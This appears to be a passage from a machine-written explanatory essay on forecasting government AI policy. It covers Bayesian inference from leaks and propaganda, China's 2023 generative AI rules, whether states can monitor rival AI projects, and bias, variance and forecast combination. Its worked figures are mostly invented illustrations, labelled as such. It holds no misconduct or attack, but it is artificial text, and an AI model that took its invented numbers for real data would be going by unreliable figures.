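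The compromise model also assumes that everyone with influence gets part of what they want. Stephen Krasner argued that presidents can overrule their subordinates, which implies a different forecast. If the president in the invented case decides alone, the forecast is 60 instead of 53, a difference far too small to test when errors are 20 points or more. After he moves to 90, the forecast is 90 if he decides alone and 62 under the compromise model. A forecaster trying to tell whether a president is bargaining or deciding alone should therefore look for cases in which he changed his mind and his advisers did not.

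## Inferring hidden decisions from public evidence

A forecaster has to work backwards from public evidence to tell whether a president overruled his advisers, or to score the position of a ministry that never argues in public. That evidence supports a suspected decision only if it would have been less likely without the decision. A dramatic speech, for example, is no evidence of a decision if the official would have given it anyway.

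### Kinds of evidence and how they mislead

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative texts | Priorities and changes in the official line | Leaders use vague wording to cover disagreement, or write for effect |
| Appointments | Whose advice a leader wants, which agency will lead | Loyalty or factional balance may explain the choice better than policy |
| Budgets and procurement | What an agency will be able to do, and roughly when | Secret spending is missing, and a purchase need not lead to use |
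| Draft and final rules | Which demands someone added or dropped | The texts do not identify who made the change, and drafters may ask for too much on purpose |
| Lobbying records | Who cares enough about a bill to pay | American filings list spending and bills, but not which side the client took |
| Leaks | Disputes, drafts and dates that officials wanted to hide | The leaker chooses what to release |
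| Interviews | Motives, and the order of events | People know the outcome and want to look good |
| Court exhibits | What people wrote before they knew the outcome | Lawyers select the documents that help their side |

Even an authoritative text can be ambiguous on the point that matters to a forecaster. In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, a word that means both "safety" and "security". A reader could take this as concern about dangerous AI systems or as a plan for tighter political control. The sentence appeared beside passages on biosecurity and cybersecurity, which slightly favours the first reading.

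Appointments reveal formal roles better than informal influence. A forecaster relying on a list of office-holders in May 2026 would have missed David Sacks, who no longer held his White House post but whose call may have stopped Trump from signing the testing order.

Procurement records are harder to fake, but incomplete. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy searched about 66,000 published Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. Their sample excluded classified purchases, which probably include some of the most important systems.

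Court exhibits and interviews can make up for each other's weaknesses. An email written before a decision is free of hindsight, but it may leave out what everyone in the office already knew. An interviewer can ask the sender for that background, and the email makes it harder for the sender to invent a better motive afterwards.

### Adding up the signals

Process tracing means reconstructing how a decision came about by asking which account best predicts the traces that investigators have found. The political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman treat it as a form of Bayesian updating, in which each piece of evidence changes the odds on a hypothesis:

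new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a government has secretly decided to make AI testing compulsory. The odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A newspaper then describes a draft order. The forecaster thinks such a story would appear 40% of the time if the government had made the decision and 10% of the time if it had not, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 1, a probability of 50%.

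The next day a broadcaster runs a similar story. If its reporter had a separate source, the likelihood ratio is again 4, so the odds rise from 1 to 4 and the probability to 80%. But the reporter may have spoken to the same official as the newspaper. The broadcast would then have been fairly likely whether or not the decision was real, because the official was already talking to the press. If that lowers the ratio to 1.5, the odds rise to 1.5 and the probability to 60%.

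The ratio for the broadcast therefore has to take the newspaper story as given:

P(broadcast | decision, newspaper story) / P(broadcast | no decision, newspaper story)

Counting repeats as independent evidence produces false certainty. If five outlets relay one leak and a forecaster counts each report separately, with a likelihood ratio of 4, the forecaster's estimate rises from 20% to 99.6%. Intelligence agencies face the same problem when analysts share their conclusions too early. *Propanal* (Terrazas, 2021), a US Army thesis on the history of propaganda analysis, describes a RAND study that recommended keeping propaganda analysts apart from political analysts so that their findings would count as independent evidence.

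A missing trace is also evidence about whether a decision was made. Suppose a budget request would appear 90% of the time if the decision had been made and 30% of the time if it had not. If the budget contains no such request, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, and a 50% probability that the decision was made falls to 12.5%.

The ratios are the forecaster's judgements. If the forecaster had given the newspaper story a ratio of 2, the probability would have been 33% instead of 50%. Forecasters can check these judgements against past cases. The CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), an internal memorandum, describes two Chinese examples. In 1971 China's Foreign Ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" about an alleged American intrusion into Chinese airspace. None of the previous 495 had led to retaliation, so analysts could safely ignore the new one. In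 December 1978 analysts found that Chinese warnings to Vietnam contained threats that China had not used since its 1962 war with India. China invaded Vietnam two months later.

The memorandum's author was promoting the method inside the agency and knew how both cases had ended. The 1978 inference also rested on a single precedent. China had fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969 and taken the western Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in 1974. If the threats had really not appeared since 1962, both clashes happened without them. So although the threats were a reason to expect an attack, their absence did little to rule one out.

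### Wartime inferences and the captured record

*Propaganda analysis* (George, 1959) is the best-known check on this kind of inference. Alexander George had worked in the American government's wartime monitoring service, where analysts studied German radio and press to infer what Nazi leaders were thinking. After the war he compared their inferences with captured German documents, especially the diaries of propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels. According to the CIA memorandum, 81% of the inferences were accurate.

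The analysts started with the content of a broadcast and asked what its makers wanted to achieve. They then asked which policy, expectation or change in circumstances would give the leadership that goal. Harold Graves, who helped to run the service, explained the idea to Congress with the example of a boy who has been in a fight. If his parents ask who won and he says the other boy didn't fight fair, they know he lost. Similarly, German stories about Allied atrocities could signal bad news from the front. The inference depended on knowing how German propagandists had behaved after earlier defeats.

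British analysts used the same kind of reasoning about Germany's secret V-weapons, the flying bombs and rockets later fired at London. A review in the CIA's files, *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, describes their argument. They assumed that Goebbels would not deliberately mislead the German public about an increase in German power, so they inferred from his promises of retaliation that some new weapon existed. They also reasoned that he would avoid making such promises too far ahead, because the public would hold him to them. Even a perfect reading of his expectations would not have given the date of the attacks, because Allied bombing delayed the weapons, and the first flying bombs hit London only in June 1944.

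The American analysts did less well on the V-weapons, and they also missed signs of German thinking about North Africa, where the Allies landed in November 1942. Nobody had told them to look for German concern there, so they kept searching for clues about an invasion across the English Channel or in northern Europe. George adds that leaders planning a surprise may decide not to prepare the public for it. Propaganda analysis would then fail just when a warning was most valuable.

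A forecaster should not expect to match the 81% figure. It covers only the inferences that George could score. If he could score 60 of every 100, and half of the other 40 were right, the overall rate would be 69%. The figure also doesn't show how well someone would have done by assuming that German policy would stay the same, and George was judging the work of his own former unit.

His yardstick, Goebbels' diary, also had faults. In *Goebbels' Principles of Propaganda*, Doob warns that Goebbels always exaggerated the importance of his own work, and that the surviving manuscript covers a limited period in which Germany was mostly suffering defeats. A propaganda minister's diary is good evidence of what a broadcast was meant to achieve, but weaker evidence of military decisions that others made.

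Inferring what leaders believe is also easier than predicting their next move, a problem George took up separately in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1955). For example, the monitoring service's first analytic report, dated 6 December 1941, noted that Radio Tokyo had become more hostile and, unlike in earlier periods of tension, was making no appeals for peace (Mercado, *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945*). Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. The analysts had correctly noticed a change in Japanese attitudes, but the broadcasts did not reveal where or when Japan would strike.

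The method's greatest success may have come in Korea. On 1 November 1950, propaganda analysts inferred from an unusual Chinese media campaign that at least 100,000 Chinese troops had entered the war. Other intelligence agencies were reporting 18,000 "volunteers", and the true number was probably above 200,000. But Terrazas also reports that officials in another CIA office thought it "dangerous" to draw conclusions about anything beyond the direction of the propaganda itself. Policymakers who asked for the evidence behind an inference often found it thin, because much of it was an analyst's familiarity with thousands of earlier broadcasts.

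### Measuring a change in the *People's Daily*

The CIA review notes that George faulted the wartime analysts for making too little use of numbers. Computers have since made it possible to analyze decades of propaganda without an expert's knowledge of context. In *Reading China* (2018), the economists Julian TszKin Chan and Weifeng Zhong used machine learning to build the Policy Change Index, which is meant to predict changes in Chinese policy.

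Chan and Zhong use the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, whose editors put what the leadership considers most important on the front page. They train a program on five years of articles to predict which ones appeared there, then test it on other articles from the same five years and on articles from the next quarter. The program should do about equally well on both if the editors' priorities are stable, so a much lower score on the new quarter means the priorities have probably changed. The index is the difference between the two scores. For instance, a score of 0.80 on the old articles and 0.60 on the new ones would give an index of 0.20.

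Chan and Zhong calculated the index from 1951 to 2018 and compared its peaks with known turning points, including the Great Leap Forward of 1958, the Cultural Revolution of 1966 and the economic reforms that began in 1978. The program calculates each quarter's figure without using later articles. This is a safeguard, but the people matching peaks to events knew Chinese history, so the test is still retrodiction and leaves room for lucky matches. Suppose historians recognised 20 major policy changes in those 67 years, and a peak counted as correct if one of them followed within 18 months. If the 18-month periods before the changes didn't overlap, they would cover 30 of the 67 years, and a peak at a random date would count as correct about 45% of the time.

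A stronger test would specify in advance how large a peak must be to be meaningful and which events qualify, then count false alarms and missed changes over the following years. Few major changes occur in a decade, so the test would take a long time.

George used secret records to check whether analysts had understood what leaders were thinking, while Chan and Zhong used public history to check whether their program had detected coming policy changes. Their index does not identify the new policy, so someone still has to read the articles the program misclassified. It could also miss a change in AI policy that never affected the front page, or give a false signal because a new editor had different taste.

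### Reconstructing China's 2023 rules on generative AI

Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has used a broader mix of evidence to study how China makes AI rules. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) and *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), he follows ideas through four layers: events in the outside world, the ideology of Xi Jinping and the Party, debate among scholars and companies, and the bureaucracy that writes the rules.

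One technique is to look for the first use of an unusual term. Before China regulated deepfakes in 2022, the tech company Tencent had promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral name for them, and the regulators adopted it. This match is strong evidence that Tencent influenced the vocabulary, because officials probably would not have chosen the same phrase by chance, but it does not show that Tencent weakened the rules. A stock phrase such as "safe and controllable" would reveal almost nothing about its source.

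The dates and texts of China's 2023 rules on generative AI are public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules the following April. Chinese lawyers and AI specialists openly criticised the draft. The July version, which six other agencies also signed, was softer. It exempted systems that developers do not offer to the public and dropped a requirement to retrain a model within three months if it produced banned content. It also added support for Chinese chips and shared computing facilities.

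The Cyberspace Administration mainly controls online content, whereas several of the new signatories are responsible for economic planning, science or industry. The passages on chips and computing fit those agencies' responsibilities. This suggests that the economic agencies bargained for a softer text, rather than that the Cyberspace Administration simply accepted companies' objections.

Another possible explanation is that all the agencies were responding to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group. On 28 April, between the draft and the final version, it called for attention to both the development of general-purpose AI and its risks. The invented figures below show how far the passages on chips and computing can help distinguish between the explanations.

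| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of seeing these passages if it is true | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic agencies bargained for changes | 33% | 0.6 | 46% |
| Cyberspace Administration accepted companies' objections | 33% | 0.2 | 15% |
| Top leaders signalled a softer approach | 33% | 0.5 | 38% |

The passages count against the explanation based on companies' objections but barely distinguish the other two, bargaining and a signal from the top. Both would produce softening, so more evidence of it would not help much. A forecaster would need evidence that only one of them predicts, such as a ministry's objections from before 28 April.

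Sheehan's reconstruction could not settle this because the Cyberspace Administration did not publish the comments it received, and no minutes of meetings between the agencies are available. Outsiders do not know who asked for the exemption, whether a ministry threatened to withhold its signature, or whether any top leader read the draft. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reads the leniency of China's AI rules as a deliberate signal of support for the industry. That reading would fit an instruction from the top at least as well as a compromise.

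Later work has extended the approach. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Scott Singer and Sheehan compare several periods of Chinese AI policy and link looser or tighter control to the leadership's confidence in China's technology and to the state of the economy. This explanation treats the leadership largely as one actor. It can account for the softening of 2023 without any bargaining between ministries, because growth was weak and ChatGPT had exposed a gap with the United States. In another 2025 study, Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest trace the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, to a network of prominent scientists and policy experts. Researchers can establish who belongs to such a body much more easily than how much the leadership listens to it.

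### Deception, selective leaks and silence

A government that knows outsiders are reading its statements can try to mislead them. Deception works by producing the same evidence whether or not the suspected decision is real. Suppose a state with a secret AI project would claim to be behind 90% of the time, and a state without one would do so 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the claim is very weak evidence of a secret project.

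Propaganda analysts reply that governments cannot lie freely, because they also use the media to direct their own officials and prepare their own public. The CIA memorandum adds that people try to keep their words consistent with their actions even when they know foreign analysts are listening. This defence is strongest for instructions that thousands of local officials have to carry out, and much weaker for statements aimed at foreigners or secrets that only a few people need to know.

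Comparing a leaked draft with the final order can overstate how far the government retreated, because opponents have a reason to leak the harshest version. The cut from 90 days to 30 in the American testing order is evidence of a large concession only if officials seriously expected to get 90. A forecaster can partly correct for this by asking who gains from a leak and whether someone with the opposite interest confirms it.

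A lack of public reports of AI failures may be just as misleading. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. These governments may prevent more failures, or they may deal with them internally before anyone outside notices. Niu favours the second explanation but presents the statistics as an exploratory test. If that explanation is right, a forecaster who counts public incidents will underestimate how many failures officials in such a country have already seen.

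Relying on past patterns is also risky. According to Bobby W., a 1983 panel that reviewed American intelligence judgements made before major historical surprises blamed the worst errors on forecasts of a single outcome, based on the prevailing wisdom and biased towards continuity. An analyst who had correctly dismissed 495 Chinese warnings would have found it hard to notice if the 496th was different. Bobby W. recommends describing several possible outcomes and listing beforehand the signs that would point to each, which also makes it harder to reinterpret the evidence later.

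### Seeing one planner where there are many

Observers can draw the wrong inference even when nobody is deceiving them. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people tend to see other governments' behaviour as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is. Officials see the confusion inside their own government, but usually see only the results of a rival's decisions, so they look for a plan that would connect those results.

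In early December 1966, American aircraft bombed targets near Hanoi while Polish diplomats were trying to arrange peace talks between the United States and North Vietnam. President Lyndon Johnson had approved the raids weeks earlier and bad weather had delayed them, but the timing made them look like a deliberate message.

Jervis based his conclusion on historical cases and psychological research. He did not measure how often observers mistakenly see coordination, and in some cases the coordination is real. But in forecasting, this bias makes a unitary-actor model look better supported when data are scarce. An observer can nearly always think of a single aim that would explain the finished laws, statements and deployments. Evidence for a disaggregated model comes from drafts, quarrels and failed proposals, which a secretive government hides, so the observer sees no disagreement and concludes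 that there is none.

A united public front is weaker evidence of real agreement in a tightly controlled political system than in an open one. Suppose a united government in either system presents a united front 95% of the time. In an open system, a divided government might manage it only 20% of the time, so a united front has a likelihood ratio of 4.75 in favour of real unity, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 83%. In a tightly controlled system, a divided government might manage it 80% of the time, so the ratio is only 1.2 and the probability rises to 54%. An analyst used to US politics who applied the ratio of 4.75 to China would be far too sure that its leaders agreed.

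Outside observers may mistake a divided government for a unified one because they can't see its internal disagreements. Better access can correct this mistake, as it did when Lieberthal and Oksenberg interviewed Chinese energy officials. The unitary-actor model, which treats a government as a single decision-maker, may still predict a divided government's choices correctly, but the absence of visible disagreement is weak evidence that it will.

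### Whether states can observe rivals' AI projects

Governments face the same problem when they try to judge one another's progress in AI, although they can use spies and satellites. MAIM, the theory that states will deter a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it, assumes they can detect such a bid in time. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is realistic because advanced AI needs large data centres and rivals can hack into AI companies or watch their scientists.

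*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, disputes this. It argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much and satellites cannot photograph it. A breakthrough might also come faster than spies can report it, and work spread across many laboratories is harder to follow. Spying could also raise tensions, because a state that discovers an intruder in its AI company cannot tell whether the intruder came to monitor the work or to steal it.

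The commentary's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025 by performing so well at a comparatively low cost. The case supports the point about algorithms but is weaker evidence that progress was unobservable. DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 the previous November and published a detailed report on the underlying model in December. Both were available to American officials, so they were surprised at least partly because they hadn't paid attention, though a company that wanted to hide its progress would not have published either.

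American and Chinese laboratories also differ in how easily the other country can observe them. According to AI Frontiers, American laboratories are easier to penetrate because their security is lax and China's counterintelligence services face fewer legal limits at home. But Chinese companies release many of their models openly, so American analysts can see directly what those models can do. The analysts would lose that advantage if the companies stopped publishing their best work.

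Part of the disagreement is about what has to be observed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ways to detect unauthorised data centres and training runs. Some, such as satellite imagery and energy monitoring, require little or no cooperation from the other state. These methods are more promising for finding a large building than for learning what its computers are doing. In the commentary's example, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, and American officials mistake the stockpile for a bid for superintelligence.

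Such mistakes could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is making a decisive bid. A monitoring system detects 80% of real bids and raises a false alarm in 10% of other cases. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a real bid is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.30.

Seven in ten alarms would be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise the probability that an alarm is real to 81%. A state deciding whether to attack may therefore benefit more from distinguishing ordinary projects from dangerous ones than from detecting a few more of the dangerous ones.

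To predict sabotage, a forecaster has to estimate what the threatened state will believe its rival is doing, and that belief may be wrong. If American officials had seen the chip stockpile but didn't know about the cloud service, a forecaster who understood China's intentions could still mispredict what the United States would do.

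## When more internal detail improves a forecast

A forecaster may be able to score the officials inside a government from public evidence, but using those scores does not always improve the forecast. Adding an official makes the model more realistic, but it also adds a position that the forecaster has to estimate. A bad estimate can make the forecast worse than if the official had been left out.

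### Bias and variance

Mean squared error, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, puts both effects on one scale. (The Brier score is the same measure applied to probabilities.) It has three parts, as Shmueli (2010) explains in *To Explain or to Predict?*:

mean squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Bias is a method's average error in one direction, perhaps because it leaves out an official who always pushes for stricter rules. Variance is how much the forecast would change if the forecaster repeated the work with different evidence. Noise is the unpredictability that would remain even with the right model and perfect estimates. It affects every model equally, so forecasters can ignore it when comparing two models.

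Leaving out a real cause adds bias to a forecast, but it can reduce variance by more. Suppose AI rules are 10 points stricter on average after a serious accident, and individual decisions vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20. A forecaster predicting a decision after an accident has eight past decisions to use, four of which followed an accident. Averaging only those four gives no bias and a variance of 20²/4, or 100. Averaging all eight halves the variance to 50 but puts the forecast 5 points off, which adds 5², or 25, to the error. The total is 75, so the forecaster does better by ignoring accidents. With more than 16 past decisions, half of them after accidents, averaging only the decisions that followed an accident would do better.

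According to Shmueli, leaving a real factor out of a model generally improves its forecasts most when the data are noisy, the cases are few, the factor's effect is small, or the factor is closely correlated with others already in the model. AI policy has few cases and noisy data, which favours simple models such as the unitary-actor model.

### Five officials or one state

Suppose a government has to choose a rule on a scale from 0 to 100. A unitary-actor forecast has a mean squared error of 400, perhaps from a bias of 16 and a standard deviation of 12 (256 + 144). The alternative is a plain average of five participants' positions. It has a bias of 5, because real bargaining does not produce an exact average, and the forecaster's scores for the participants have errors with a standard deviation of d. If those errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the mean squared error is

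5² + d²/5 = 25 + d²/5.

The average does better when d is below about 43. This limit is generous, because if officials' positions were spread evenly along the scale, a forecaster who knew nothing and scored everyone at 50 would have errors with a standard deviation of only 29.

The errors will not be independent if all five scores come from the same few informants. A White House source who thinks everyone is more hawkish than they are will push all the scores the same way. If the errors for any two of n participants have a correlation of ρ, then

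variance of the average = d² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

With five participants whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a mean squared error of 25 + 0.84d², which is lower than the unitary-actor forecast's 400 only when d is below about 21. At a d of 25, the average's mean squared error is 550, whereas it would be 150 if the errors were independent.

Adding participants helps little, because only the second term in the brackets shrinks. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the first term as constant regardless of the number of experts. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, express the loss as the smaller number of independent sources that would be equally informative. Here that number is n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Five sources with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 1.2 independent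 ones, and a thousand would be equivalent to 1.25.

A correlation of 0.8 is high but plausible. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, cites research that found an average correlation of 0.6 among managers' sales forecasts. Those managers were all predicting the same thing, whereas the five scores concern different officials, so the errors in the scores might be less correlated.

Asking several AI models to score the officials might not help either. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) cites an experiment in which nine language models from seven families judged logical relations between sentences and together provided about as much information as two independent votes. That ratio applies only to those models and tasks, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

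### Models that depend on one or two positions

If a forecast is the plain average of five officials' positions, a mistake about one official shifts it by only a fifth of the mistake. Some procedural models enlarge mistakes instead. Suppose one participant proposes a policy and a second can only accept or reject it. The current policy is at 0, the proposer wants 100 and the second participant wants 30. The second participant will accept anything up to 60, which is as far from 30 as the current policy is, so the model predicts 60. If the forecaster wrongly places the second participant at 38, the prediction becomes 76, so an 8-point mistake about the participant shifts the forecast by 16 points.

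Slapin's *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* simulated 150 disputes in which this procedural model was true, then added random errors to the data. Errors with a standard deviation of 8 shifted the procedural model's predictions by about 14 points on average, and a bargaining model's by about 9. A statistical comparison then gave the procedural model more weight than the bargaining model in fewer than 2% of the simulations.

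Similarly, when researchers randomly reclassified some of the recorded positions in real disputes over EU budget rules, the average error changed by 5.5 points for procedural models and by 1.1 for bargaining models such as the compromise model. A procedural forecast can jump from one end of the scale to the other if the forecaster misjudges a government whose consent is essential. Modelling procedure can help when the positions are well documented, but an average is safer otherwise.

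Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014), in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*, reply that Slapin assumed an unrealistic spread of positions. In their own simulations, when a procedural model was the true one, it predicted best even with large errors in the data. Poor data are therefore not always a reason to leave procedure out of a model.

Leaving out a detail can harm a forecast more than estimating it badly. *The merits of adding complexity* finds that the spending participants in EU politics want often depends on the policy they expect. In AI policy, a finance ministry might pay for 20 testers if a law covers three models and 200 if it covers thirty. A forecaster who scored the budget and the law separately would miss this link. The study concludes that ignoring such links may have substantially biased earlier comparisons of models of EU decision-making, especially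 for models that exclude some outcomes as unacceptable.

### Averaging the two forecasts

A forecaster who cannot tell which model is better can average their forecasts. If each has a mean squared error of 400 and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average has an error of

(400 + 400 + 2 × 0.3 × 400) / 4 = 260.

With a correlation of 0.9 it would be 380, hardly an improvement. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) warn in *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than 50 years of research, that combining forecasts is unlikely to help if they use largely the same information. A unitary-actor forecast based on military and economic data and a disaggregated forecast based on officials' statements should share fewer mistakes than two forecasts based on the same newspaper.

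Both forecasts share the same noise. If noise accounts for 120 of each forecast's error of 400, their errors will have a correlation of 0.3 even when the models' own mistakes are unrelated, and averaging cannot bring the error below 120.

Combining forecasts can reduce error substantially. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports that in the example that started research on combining forecasts, averaging two forecasts reduced the mean squared error to 150, from 188 for the better one. Correcting each combined forecast for the previous one's error brought it down to 103. That correction needs a regular series of outcomes, which AI policy does not provide.

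A plain average can be the safer choice even when one forecast is weaker. Suppose the errors are 400 and 625, again with a correlation of 0.3. A plain average has an error of 331. The best possible weights, about 66% and 34%, reduce it to 314, but a forecaster who is wrong about which model is better and reverses the weights gets 384. Weighting the forecasts unequally could therefore reduce the error by 17 or increase it by 52. This helps explain why simple averages often beat elaborate weighting. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites theoretical work showing that the gain from ideal weights is often smaller than the error in estimating them.

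Probabilities can be averaged too. The two forecasters who gave compulsory American testing a 40% and a 10% chance would average 25%. If testing does not arrive within the year, the averaged forecast has a squared error of 0.063, while the two separate forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.085. If it does arrive, the figures are 0.563 and 0.585. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober et al., 2014) defines a crowd as wise if its combined judgement has a lower expected squared error than a member picked at random. The 25% forecast meets that definition whatever happens, although one of the two forecasters will always have done better.

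### Conditional forecasts

An average of 25% hides the reason for the disagreement. A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if some other event occurs, makes the reasoning easier to check. Suppose the forecaster at 10% sees a 20% chance of a serious AI-enabled attack on the United States during the year. She expects a testing requirement to follow 30% of the time after an attack and 5% of the time otherwise:

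0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10.

If the attack happens, her forecast rises to 30% without any new modelling.

Conditional forecasts can also show which model is better, if the forecaster says in advance which observation would favour each one. Suppose an attack happens and the same officials stay in their posts. The unitary-actor model might give a 70% chance that the president will back compulsory testing within 90 days, because the national interest has changed. The disaggregated model might give 20%, because the opponents of testing are as influential as before. A forecaster who started with equal confidence in the two models would raise the probability of the unitary-actor model to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or 78%, if the president backed testing within that time, and lower it to 27% if he did not.

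In the opposite test, a leading opponent of testing leaves while the threat stays the same. Only the disaggregated model then predicts a change in policy. However, a president may dismiss an adviser because he has already decided to back testing, in which case the departure did not cause the change. A resignation because of illness would be a cleaner test. Neither model's prediction can be scored if the condition never occurs.

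### When nobody knows the size of the errors

All these calculations assume that the forecaster knows the bias, the spread of the errors and their correlation, but nobody knows these figures for AI policy. Wang and colleagues note that the relationships between forecasters' errors usually have to be estimated, and AI policy has few past forecasts to estimate them from. Extreme errors may also be more common than the standard deviation suggests. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found this pattern in experts' percentage errors, and also found that agreement among experts does not predict how well a panel will perform.

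Agreement among informants can mislead when their errors are correlated. If several informants score the same official with errors that have a standard deviation of 21 and a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation among their scores will be only about 9, so they will look more than twice as accurate as they are. Disagreement is more informative, since it shows that at least some of them are wrong. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Expert Interviews* found mostly acceptable agreement among experts on European integration, and more agreement on salient issues, but this is reassuring only if the experts had separate sources.

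The formulas can still help a forecaster decide what to find out next. The following table again uses the average of five officials' positions, with d set at 30 and a correlation of 0.8.

| Change | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 781 |
| Remove the bias of 5 completely | 756 |
| Score 20 officials instead of five, using the same informants | 754 |
| Keep the five officials but find an independent source for each | 205 |

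Only the last change brings the average below the unitary-actor model's 400. It is the most useful of the three whenever d is above about 6, so a rough estimate of d is enough to show that independent sources help more than a longer list of officials.

Better sources cannot correct a model that is wrong about who decides. In the chip-export example, the compromise model is off by 28 points if the president changes his mind and decides alone. That bias adds 784 to the mean squared error even when every score is perfect. Evidence about whether the president bargains with his advisers would then improve the forecast more than another interview about what they want.

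### Planning for several responses

Some decisions do not require a precise forecast. Suppose an allied government can spend 1 million dollars preparing to share test results with the United States, and the preparation will be worth 20 million if American testing becomes compulsory and nothing otherwise. Preparing is then worth the cost if the probability of compulsory testing is above 5%, so forecasters who estimate it at 10% and 40% would both recommend it. If the preparation would be worth only 5 million, the threshold rises to 20%. The two forecasters would then disagree, and a better forecast could change the decision.

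Other methods do not use probabilities. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments ask which of their abilities would be useful across many different crises. It notes that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19.

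One planning method starts with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. For each kind, planners choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, and write a scenario for every combination. They then rate each government ability against each scenario, considering whether it would apply, whether officials could use it in time without special preparation, whether there is a substitute, how effective it would be, and what harm it might cause to others.

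A government can then apply its own decision rule to the ratings. It might use a "no-regret" rule, which favours abilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects, or a stricter rule, which counts only abilities that would stop the crisis. In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Under the stricter rule, however, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use qualified in 32%, the highest share of any ability.

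These results are only illustrative, because the team did the ratings itself and covered only 13 of its 65 government abilities, each at most twice. Leaving out probabilities also doesn't make the method neutral, because the choice of scenarios implicitly weights them. The paper notes that 12 of 15 American national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of abilities.

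The pilot covers crises, but an outsider could apply the same approach to a government's possible responses. A hospital network that depends on an American AI model might consider compulsory testing, continued voluntary testing and a ban on exporting the model. A contract with a second supplier would help if testing delayed an update or a ban cut off access, and would do little harm otherwise. The network would still have to decide when to pay for it. Mengesha and colleagues recommend reviewing plans at signposts agreed in advance, but their method does not specify what should trigger spending. The network could set its own trigger, such as a House committee approving an export ban, and would then only need to forecast whether that left enough time to switch.

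## Forecasting by judgement, analogy, role-play and simulation

Many people who forecast government decisions never write down a model of who decides. They rely on their own judgement, look for a similar case, or ask others to act out the dispute. An explicit model is worth the extra work only if it beats these methods.

### The record of expert judgement

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts in politics, universities, business and journalism, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The Long Now Foundation puts the total at 28,000 forecasts, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000. The totals probably differ because experts gave a separate probability for each possible outcome of a question, and a typical question had three, such as less, the same or more of something.

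Tetlock described serious overconfidence as his main finding in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. But the experts were far better than the Berkeley undergraduates who answered the same kinds of question, which Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, thinks commentators tend to overlook. Neither years of experience nor forecasting within one's own field made much difference to accuracy.

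Thinking style mattered more. Tetlock called experts who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs", and those who combine many smaller ideas "foxes". According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, even the best foxes' forecasts explained only 20% of the variance in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' explained less than 7%. Hedgehogs even did worse in their own fields than outside them. Their results are a reason not to use one model, whether unitary or disaggregated, for every decision.

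From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament. Five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, by Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, attributes the team's accuracy in the first two years to probability training, teamwork, and grouping together the best performers, who became known as superforecasters.

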